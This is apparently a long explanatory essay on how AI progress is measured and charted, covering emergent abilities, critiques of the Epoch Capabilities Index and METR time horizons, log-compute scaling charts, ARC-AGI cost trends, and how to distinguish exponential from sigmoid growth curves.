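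Vaintrob still trusts benchmarks for roughly ranking models, recording when a model first passes a milestone, and measuring how far one group of models lags behind another. She rejects extending the trend line, as well as claims that progress is slowing or that AI is halfway to some goal. She doubts that combining many benchmarks would cancel out the distortions, because benchmark designers face the same pressures, such as the need for tests that separate the current models. She guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth about three independent ones.

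She is more relaxed about scales with natural units, and METR's time horizons are her main example. (She mentions that she is friends with one of the people who worked on them.)

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about distorted scales in the debate over *emergent abilities*. Wei and colleagues used this term in 2022 for tasks on which language models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, then do much better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the examples. If the jumps are real, results from small models are poor predictors of how larger ones will perform.

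In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets credit only if every token in its answer is correct (a token is a word or part of a word). If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the answer has *L* tokens, its expected score is p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
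|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% |

The chance per token rises by ten points each time, while the score barely moves at first and then rises sharply. The scoring rule g(p) = p^L has a positive second derivative when *L* is above 1, so it bends a straight line upward. Ord's constant-hazard model uses the same arithmetic, with minutes in place of tokens. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct text.

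A pass mark distorts progress even more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark records only whether that score is above some threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A pass mark doesn't preserve the order of the scores, because every model that fails gets the same 0. No relabelling of the results can recover the progress made below the threshold.

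Later researchers found jumps that scoring doesn't fully explain. An order-preserving transformation can bend a rising curve but can't make a flat one rise, so it matters whether a finer measure was already improving before the jump. Du and colleagues checked this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by testing partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right option and the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors in those probabilities. All three jumped once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

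*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random seed used in training. On an addition task, their results fell into clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at the same point, though only in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some jumps might be genuine, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

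A smooth underlying curve isn't always the right one to plot. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer also depends on what the measure shows about mastery of the task. Someone who needs the exact answer to a ten-digit sum gains little from a model that gets nine of the digits right, so exact match is the useful scale for them and the jump on it is real.

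### Lewis's case against both charts

Vaintrob makes an exception for time horizons, but Gregory Lewis (2026) does not. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, he contrasts the nearly straight ECI chart with the steeply rising time-horizon chart. He thinks they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither measures AI capability.

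He starts with claims that AI is improving exponentially, that it has hit a wall, or that a new model was a big leap. Making any of these claims means comparing the sizes of gaps in capability, which requires an interval scale. Test scores rarely provide one. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. The score has to reflect skill at such questions, and that skill has to reflect mathematical ability in general. Scores can still rank pupils correctly when both relationships are only approximate, but both must be almost exact for the gaps between scores to match the gaps in ability.

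The sizes of the gaps on the ECI depend on Epoch's use of a logistic curve. On this curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two, before Epoch adjusts for the benchmark's slope. A straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits the data about equally well. In the paper behind the index, the two fits had R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

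Lewis doesn't think that this choice changes the broad trend much. He is more concerned by the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the data determine the capability scores only up to an order-preserving transformation, and acceleration no longer has a fixed meaning. Benchmark designers also keep making new tests to separate the latest models, so the measuring instrument changes along with what it measures. (Lewis suspects that this could explain an apparent speed-up in 2024 on both charts.)

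For METR's chart, he compares each model's time horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that it completes. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the score, and the horizon doubles with every 6 percentage points or so. If successive models scored 40%, 46% and 52%, the horizon would therefore about double each time. Steady gains in the score look exponential when horizons are plotted in minutes, but look steady on the ECI.

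The figure of 6 points is about what we would expect from the range of task lengths alone. METR's original tasks took humans from 1 second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. If METR had spread the tasks evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would have added about 6% of the tasks to those within reach. If it had spaced them evenly in minutes instead, going from 1 hour to 2 would have added about 3%, and going from 8 hours to 16 about 27%. The raw score would then have risen roughly in proportion to the horizon itself. So the near-straight relationship supports Lewis's claim that the charts are one picture redrawn, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is the better measure of ability.

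Lewis argues separately for the logarithm, suggesting that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and the person's ability. Psychologists find that completion times, from simple reactions to untimed tests, roughly follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Differences in ability also seem to multiply the time a person takes. METR's contractors fit this pattern, taking several times as long as its own staff on the same fixes. If Lewis is right, equal steps in a model's ability will make its horizon grow exponentially, because of how humans slow down on hard tasks. But "ability" is again a quantity from a statistical model, so how meaningful its steps are depends on that model's assumptions.

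The update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. The gain of 426 minutes is more than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update added only 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2's 2-second horizon and Opus 4.5's.

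Exponential growth always has this property, because a quantity that doubles gains as much as it had accumulated before. Dividing every horizon by ten, to account for real work being messier than METR's tasks, doesn't change how the gaps compare. Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, its confidence interval is very wide, and its gain on the 80% time horizon was only 40% as large as all earlier progress combined. However, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier progress combined on both horizons, and those measurements are less noisy.

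The test case is persuasive if one shares the intuition that Opus 4.6 was a moderate improvement. It shows that minutes don't match what people usually mean by capability, but not which scale does. Capability indices can conflict with intuition too. The paper behind the ECI estimated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people had found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the jump feel smaller, or that the sparse data on early models may have made the estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are mostly artefacts of the modelling assumptions.

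### Reasons to prefer one scale

When a bank balance doubles, it gains as much as it held before, and that is a meaningful comparison because the balance measures money directly. A similar argument can be made for measuring AI time horizons in minutes. Time has a true zero, and employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can handle tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Lewis calls this "not a crazy bid", but he thinks that horizons and economic value are only loosely connected. As horizons rose from about 1 hour to 5 hours during 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

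The time horizon is also an indirect measure, because it comes from a fitted curve. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Better results can therefore lower a model's score, so even the ranking of models by time horizon isn't completely reliable.

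Epoch can defend the ECI by pointing to the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On any one benchmark, a gain of 10 ECI points should multiply a model's odds by the same factor wherever the model starts. With Epoch's slopes, the factor is about 8.2 for ARC-AGI and 2.2 for WeirdML, so equal gaps on the ECI have a precise meaning within each benchmark but not the same meaning across benchmarks. The factor would be the same across a set of benchmarks with identical slopes. Lewis accepts that such a set could produce a true interval scale, but the scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions rather than how capable they are.

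Epoch AI says that the steepness of the ECI trend is meaningless on its own, but that a change in steepness indicates faster or slower progress. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark.

In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one commenter argues that the ECI uses more data, and more varied data, than METR's suite, so if AI progress really is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon. Variety helps because the odd spacing of tasks in one benchmark matters less when there are 40 others, but the shared pressures Vaintrob describes limit how much it helps. Another commenter prefers time horizons because a 50% chance of completing two-hour software tasks is meaningful by itself, while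 a benchmark score is useful only for comparisons.

Predictive accuracy can also be a reason to choose one scale over another. In chess, the Elo system converts the gap between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. It originally used the normal distribution, which underestimated how often much weaker players win. Switching to a logistic curve improved the predictions, which gave chess players a reason to prefer the new rating gaps.

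AI researchers could test their scales in the same way, but the most informative scores are near 0% and 100%, where Lewis says benchmark data are too noisy to show which scale is right. Time horizons have the same problem. METR's curve fits its data only slightly better than the Weibull distribution but gives a 99% time horizon 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

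Lewis would directly measure the outcome that people care about. For cyberattack risk, he suggests looking at evidence such as incidents and insurance premiums. For AI as a whole, he considers economic indicators the least bad option, since a doubling of unemployment obviously matters in a way that an ECI of 300 doesn't. One reader of the essay agreed that revenue is "a pretty nice number", but pointed out that extending the trend would make Anthropic's revenue equal to the rest of gross world product in about three years.

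## Logarithmic compute axes and the cost of progress

A chart of AI progress over time doesn't show how much money or *compute* (the number of calculations a computer performs) the progress required. Other charts put one of these on the horizontal axis. That axis is usually logarithmic, so a line can rise steadily even though each further gain requires far more money or compute than the last.

### OpenAI's o1 charts

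The best-known examples are the o1 charts mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 was the company's first *reasoning model*, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Both charts show accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering, or *inference* compute. The dots rise in a nearly straight line in both charts.

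Ord coined *log-x chart* for graphs with a logarithmic horizontal axis in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). He thinks they mislead people who are used to log vertical axes, where a straight line understates how fast something is growing. On a log-x chart, a straight line hides how fast the costs are growing. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, read the inference chart the same way.

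With *C* for compute, the equation for such a line is:

score = a + b · log₁₀ C

Each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points, so a gain of *g* points requires 10^(g/b) times as much compute. If *b* is 10 and a score of 40% costs $1 per question, a score of 60% costs $100 per question at the same price per unit of compute.

| Score | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |

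Reaching 70% costs 1,000 times as much as reaching 40%. If prices fall tenfold, the whole line moves one step to the left and the cost of reaching 70% drops from $1,000 to $100, but that is still 1,000 times the new cost of reaching 40%.

Since scores can't pass 100%, Ord expects an S-curve that looks straight from about 20% to 80%. He points out that brute force also produces such a curve. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any succeeded. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 10 attempts give a 10% chance, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 make success almost certain. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he can't confirm it from OpenAI's charts because they have no numbers on the compute axis.

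OpenAI published three AIME scores for o1 with known numbers of attempts. The model got 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000. The selection method changed along with the number of attempts, so the three scores don't lie on a single curve.

Ord is more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau than by a shift to the left. His example of a steeper line comes from alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets game-playing programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but pruning halves the exponent, so the line on a log-x chart becomes twice as steep. He also points to a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, on which human scores rise more steeply with extra time than AI models' scores do.

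### Power laws in pretraining

During *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, loss falls with compute according to the power law that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Its exponent of about −0.05 means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord reads this off their chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute increases a millionfold. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI companies had already achieved one such halving. Another would take a million times more compute, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

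Later fits add a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this one in 2022, in the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss floor, an estimate of how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. If compute is split optimally between *N* and *D*, the loss above this floor is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI corrected the fit in 2024, and their values reduce this to about 50 times.

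On log-log axes, the floor bends the straight line into a curve that flattens out. Ord considers this worse than a power law, and he is right about total loss, since no amount of compute can halve a loss that is already less than twice the floor. But the part above the floor, which is the only part that can be improved, falls much faster as compute grows than Kaplan's exponent suggests.

Loss is also a poor guide to how useful a model is. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of −0.05, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet he calls both steps very perceptible leaps.

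### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The training compute in the o1 chart went into *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is adjusted to favour whatever led to correct ones. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slope of that chart with that of the inference chart. Although the horizontal axes are unnumbered, Ord judges that each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. He also uses a chart, based on a different version of AIME, from OpenAI's launch video for o3, o1's successor.

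| Kind of compute | Increase | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| RL, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 17 |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 16 |

The RL lines are about half as steep as the inference lines, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute to give the same gain. Increasing RL compute 100-fold gives about the same gain as increasing inference compute 10-fold, and increasing RL compute 10,000-fold gives about the same gain as increasing inference compute 100-fold.

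Ord checks this rule against other OpenAI charts. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, so o1 should need about three times (√10) as many tokens to match it, which is roughly what OpenAI's chart shows. On two benchmarks, o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL training, but Ord infers this increase from the rule itself, so the comparison isn't an independent test.

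Epoch AI supports his reading of the o3 chart. It argues that the axis can't show total training compute, because the early points would then be models that OpenAI had barely pretrained. The evidence is still limited, since it comes mostly from one company and one exam, and newer models may have improved for reasons other than RL.

Companies pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model. RL was cheap to scale up at first because companies had done so little of it. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training bill grows by only 9%. Once RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025.

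Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) estimates how much RL and longer answers each contributed to the gains of one reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord assumes that Anthropic built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 points at the same answer length, and answers up to 30 times longer added 28. Longer answers accounted for 63% of the gain on a science benchmark and 92% on a mock AIME. But RL taught the model to use long answers, so this split doesn't show that RL was a poor investment.

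### What an extra point is worth

Some gains in score are worth far more than others. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the usual 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Paying for 200 times as many attempts may be worthwhile for someone who needs a gold-medal solution, but it would waste money if an average one were enough.

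Ord accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than benchmark scores. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ben West asks Ord about two OpenAI graphs that show compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. West suggests that the value of AI may be growing exponentially alongside its cost, and thinks it is too simple to assume that doubling a model's time horizon only doubles its value.

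Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if something as messy as revenue rose in almost exact proportion to compute. He thinks revenue more likely determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Two years of tripling is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### The falling cost of ARC-AGI-1

The price of a given score can also fall quickly. ARC Prize tracks this by plotting scores on ARC-AGI-1, its first set of puzzles, against cost per task on a log axis. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 172 times the compute.

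OpenAI hadn't set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated one. Sherwood News reported that the estimate for the expensive setting began at about $3,400 per task and later rose to as much as $30,000, when ARC Prize switched to the prices of another model, o1-pro. In December 2025 ARC Prize revised its estimates again using o3-pro prices, and it now gives $26 per task for the cheap setting and $4,560 for the expensive one. Repricing shifts both data points by the same distance along a log cost axis, so the slope stays at about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost.

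In his Forethought essay, Ord objected to the common conclusion that AI had gone from 32%, o1's best score, to 88% in three months, because nobody had tested o1 and the o3 preview at the same cost. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on some of ARC's public puzzles. Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut costs about fourfold a year, so the thousandfold cost gap between o3 and a human worker would take about five years to close. He was fairly sure it would take less than six. ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 per task, expected AI to become competitive "within a fairly short timeline".

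Costs fell much faster than Ord expected. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini got 21% for about five cents per task, while o1-pro cost about $11 per task for a similar score. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists two Google models whose scores nearly match the o3 preview's.

| Score | o3 preview, December 2024 | Google model, November 2025 | Fall in cost |
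|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | $26 | $0.49 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 53 times |
| 87.5% | $4,560 | About $44 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, provisional) | 103 times |

On a log axis, the cheaper point moved left by 1.7 tenfold steps in eleven months and the more expensive one by 2.0, so the whole curve shifted by a similar amount. A fourfold fall per year would have shifted the curve by about half a step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored higher, reaching 98% for $0.52 per task, about the same cost as Gemini 3 Pro, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. It was on the leaderboard by March 19, 2026, according to a copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*. About 14 months after Ord's forecast, AI had therefore passed the o3 preview's best score at well below the cost of a human.

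Scores on ARC-AGI-1 can't rise much further. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles got 97% and 98%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scored 97.5% at both reasoning settings tested. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the higher setting raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%.

This is one popular benchmark that developers had good reason to improve on, so prices for other abilities may have fallen more slowly. The starting price is also an estimate for a model that nobody could buy. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41% at its low setting, compared with 76% for the preview.

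The cost of a task can rise even when the price per token stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than its predecessor at the same price per token. The newer model scored 3 points higher on the company's index, but it wrote 30% more tokens per task and took more turns on some tests.

### From compute growth to yearly progress

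Diminishing returns to compute can still produce steady progress over time, as long as compute keeps growing exponentially. If compute grows by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it is C₀ · k^t, where C₀ is the starting amount. Putting this into the log-x equation gives:

score = a + b · log₁₀ C₀ + (b · log₁₀ k) · t

The first two terms are constant, so the score rises by *b* · log₁₀ *k* points every year. Plotted against time, the score forms a straight line, even though each year's gain takes *k* times as much compute as the last.

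In January 2025, Ord used Epoch AI estimates that each year training compute grows fourfold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, which together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. If *b* is 10 points and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, slower compute growth has the following effect.

| Yearly growth in compute | Points per year from compute | Points per year including algorithms | Years to go from 40% to 70% |
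|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.0 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 3.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| None | 0 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

When *k* falls from 4 to 2, the contribution from compute halves, because log 2 is half of log 4. Total progress falls by only 28%. If compute stops growing, the score still rises at 44% of the original rate.

The table shows that Ord's pessimism about resources is compatible with rapid progress over time, and he accepts both. It also shows that a forecast depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a slowdown in compute growth could slow algorithmic progress too.

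### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which it does. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute, *C*, multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor, *A*. Researchers raise *A* by running experiments, which take compute *E*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If *E* grows exponentially, this rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*.

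The time horizon and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates since about 2019. In this model, that implies a power law between the horizon and *A* · *C*, with some exponent γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, then:

growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress does not offset the slowdown, because it slows in the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take 0.95 for λ/β from other work, which makes the multiplier about 0.9. That is close to the ratio observed at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. They use the observed ratio in their forecast.

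They tested the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes with nearly identical training methods. Most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. A single slope fit the 30 data points with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after they corrected for how well each model's compute was divided between size and training data. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

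OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, implied that its compute would keep growing at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slow down. Putting this slowdown into the model moves the projected date of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the projected date is seven years later than on the simple trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14 in 2028. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level then arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives 42 months late. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed declining returns to compute, as the flattening at the top suggests, their projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

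The model leaves out human researchers, but adding them makes little difference. In a rough calculation where OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its recent pace, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A more important assumption is that AI systems never speed up research enough to overcome the shortage of compute. Kwa and colleagues expected compute limits to cause some slowing, but thought companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They also considered substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

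Joel Becker of METR has since become less worried about the slowdown. In *Straight lines on graphs*, on his joelbkr blog, he says that treating all algorithmic progress as limited by compute may have been too aggressive, and that AI labour could outweigh the slowdown. He now leans towards expecting remarkable milestones before compute growth slows at all.

METR's later measurements make this plausible. A one-month horizon (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. At the 131-day doubling time from METR's January 2026 update, AI would get there in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. At the original doubling time of 207 days, it would take until spring 2028. The starting point is very uncertain, though, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide.

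In the discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord predicts that compute growth will contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, unless researchers find a new way to use it. He expects only slight slowing in 2026 and a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He also warns that time horizons may keep rising partly because companies spend more on inference. METR's chart doesn't show that cost, so an unbroken trend in time horizons could hide a sharp rise in the price of each task.

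## Telling exponential, sigmoid and superexponential curves apart

METR's straight-line trend in time horizons should bend down if growth in compute slows, and up if AI systems start to speed up AI research. A forecaster who fits a curve to past time horizons has to assume one of these bends or neither, and the data so far provide little basis for choosing.

### Five curves and what drives them

| Curve | Formula | Growth per unit of time | Doubling time |
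|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | b | Lengthens |
| Exponential | y = a · e^(kt) | ky | Constant |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | ky(1 − y/K) | Lengthens |
| Double exponential | y = e^(a + b·e^(ct)) | bc · e^(ct) · y | Shrinks |
| Hyperbolic | y = 1 / (k(T − t)) | ky² | Shrinks to zero |

*K* is the ceiling of the logistic curve, *t₀* is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and *T* is the date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite. The other letters are constants.

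Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth happens when a quantity grows in proportion to its current size, as with dividing bacteria, or when something else that grows exponentially drives it, as compute may drive time horizons. The logistic curve, the most common *sigmoid* (S-shaped) curve, starts almost exponentially. Its growth rate is multiplied by 1 − *y*/*K*, which shrinks toward zero as *y* approaches the ceiling *K*.

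Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, says logistic growth requires something that multiplies and a niche with limited capacity. He argues that a forecaster who fits an S-curve should either have good reason to expect both or have data that already cover a large part of the curve. A percentage score has an obvious limit of 100%, but it's much less clear what would limit time horizons, since tasks have no maximum length.

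The last two curves are *superexponential*, meaning that their doubling time keeps shrinking. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In a hyperbola, the growth rate is proportional to *y*, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

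When a formula reaches infinity, it has usually stopped describing anything real, but time horizons may be an exception. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do every task expert humans can do, at some success rate, would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. It could do tasks of any length without being infinitely capable.

These invented curves all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year:

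| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 16 | 1 | 2 | 3.75 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Double exponential | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | Infinite | – | – |

The superexponential curves diverge from the exponential immediately, although gentler ones wouldn't. The logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential in year 2.

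### Why early data hide a ceiling

Long before *t₀*, a logistic curve is almost exactly the exponential E = K · e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic formula by *E* gives y/E = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/K. So:

y = E · (1 − y/K)

When the curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is therefore the same percentage below its early exponential. For example, it is 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below, which is one doubling. The table applies this to a time horizon that initially doubles every 207 days, as in METR's original estimate.

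| Share of the ceiling reached | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings below the early exponential | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1 | 2 |
| Time relative to the halfway point | 3.8 years before | 1.8 years before | 11 months before | 0 | 11 months after |
| Current doubling time | 209 days | 230 days | 276 days | 414 days | 828 days |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to reveal gaps this small in any one model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the limited choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions, which is as large as the whole gap at the halfway point. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is 2.3 times the estimate, and on the older set of tasks it was 4.4 times.

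This comparison is a little unfair to METR. Errors shared by every model don't bend the trend line, so several models in a row could reveal a bend too small to see in any one of them. Errors that mainly affect the newest models are a bigger problem, because they look just like a curve starting to level off.

METR found one such error in its own work. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, which inflated the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent estimates by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A logistic curve at 20% of its ceiling falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by the same 20%.

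Other reasonable choices matter as much. METR reports that using a different success curve can lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons too. Correcting them might lower those horizons by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. If the newest models fell a third below the trend, a forecaster couldn't tell whether AI was approaching a limit or METR had changed its statistical methods.

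*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers growth that is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. Two such curves with different ceilings can be identical before either slows, so even infinitely many error-free measurements from that period couldn't tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve avoids this problem only by assuming that the slowdown begins immediately and follows a fixed pattern.

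Real growth needn't follow that pattern. The first buyers of a new technology may behave quite differently from the majority, and then early sales contain no information about how many people will eventually buy it. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each spreading through a small group and a large one. Although the groups differed in immunity and incubation time, the two case curves matched for 18 days and then separated sharply. A logistic curve fitted to the first 18 days would still give a ceiling, but the confidence in it would be unjustified.

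### The inflection point depends on the scale

On a linear axis, a logistic curve bends upward until it reaches half its ceiling and downward after that. The point where it switches is its *inflection point*. The curve looks different on a log axis. The slope of ln *y* is k(1 − y/K), which falls from the very beginning, and the rate at which that slope changes is:

−k² · (y/K) · (1 − y/K)

This is negative whenever *y* is between 0 and *K*. The logarithm of a logistic curve therefore bends downward everywhere and has no inflection point.

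If horizons were approaching a ceiling along a logistic curve, the line on METR's usual logarithmic chart would gradually flatten rather than form an S, and the doubling time would lengthen as in the table above. At the inflection point on a linear chart, horizons would be gaining more minutes per month than ever before, but their doubling time would already be twice as long as at the start. The line on the logarithmic chart would therefore be half as steep.

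The logarithm of the horizon can also follow a sigmoid, which makes the curve S-shaped on the log axis. The inflection point then comes later on the linear axis than on the log axis, so a forecast of "sigmoid" progress is incomplete unless the forecaster specifies the scale.

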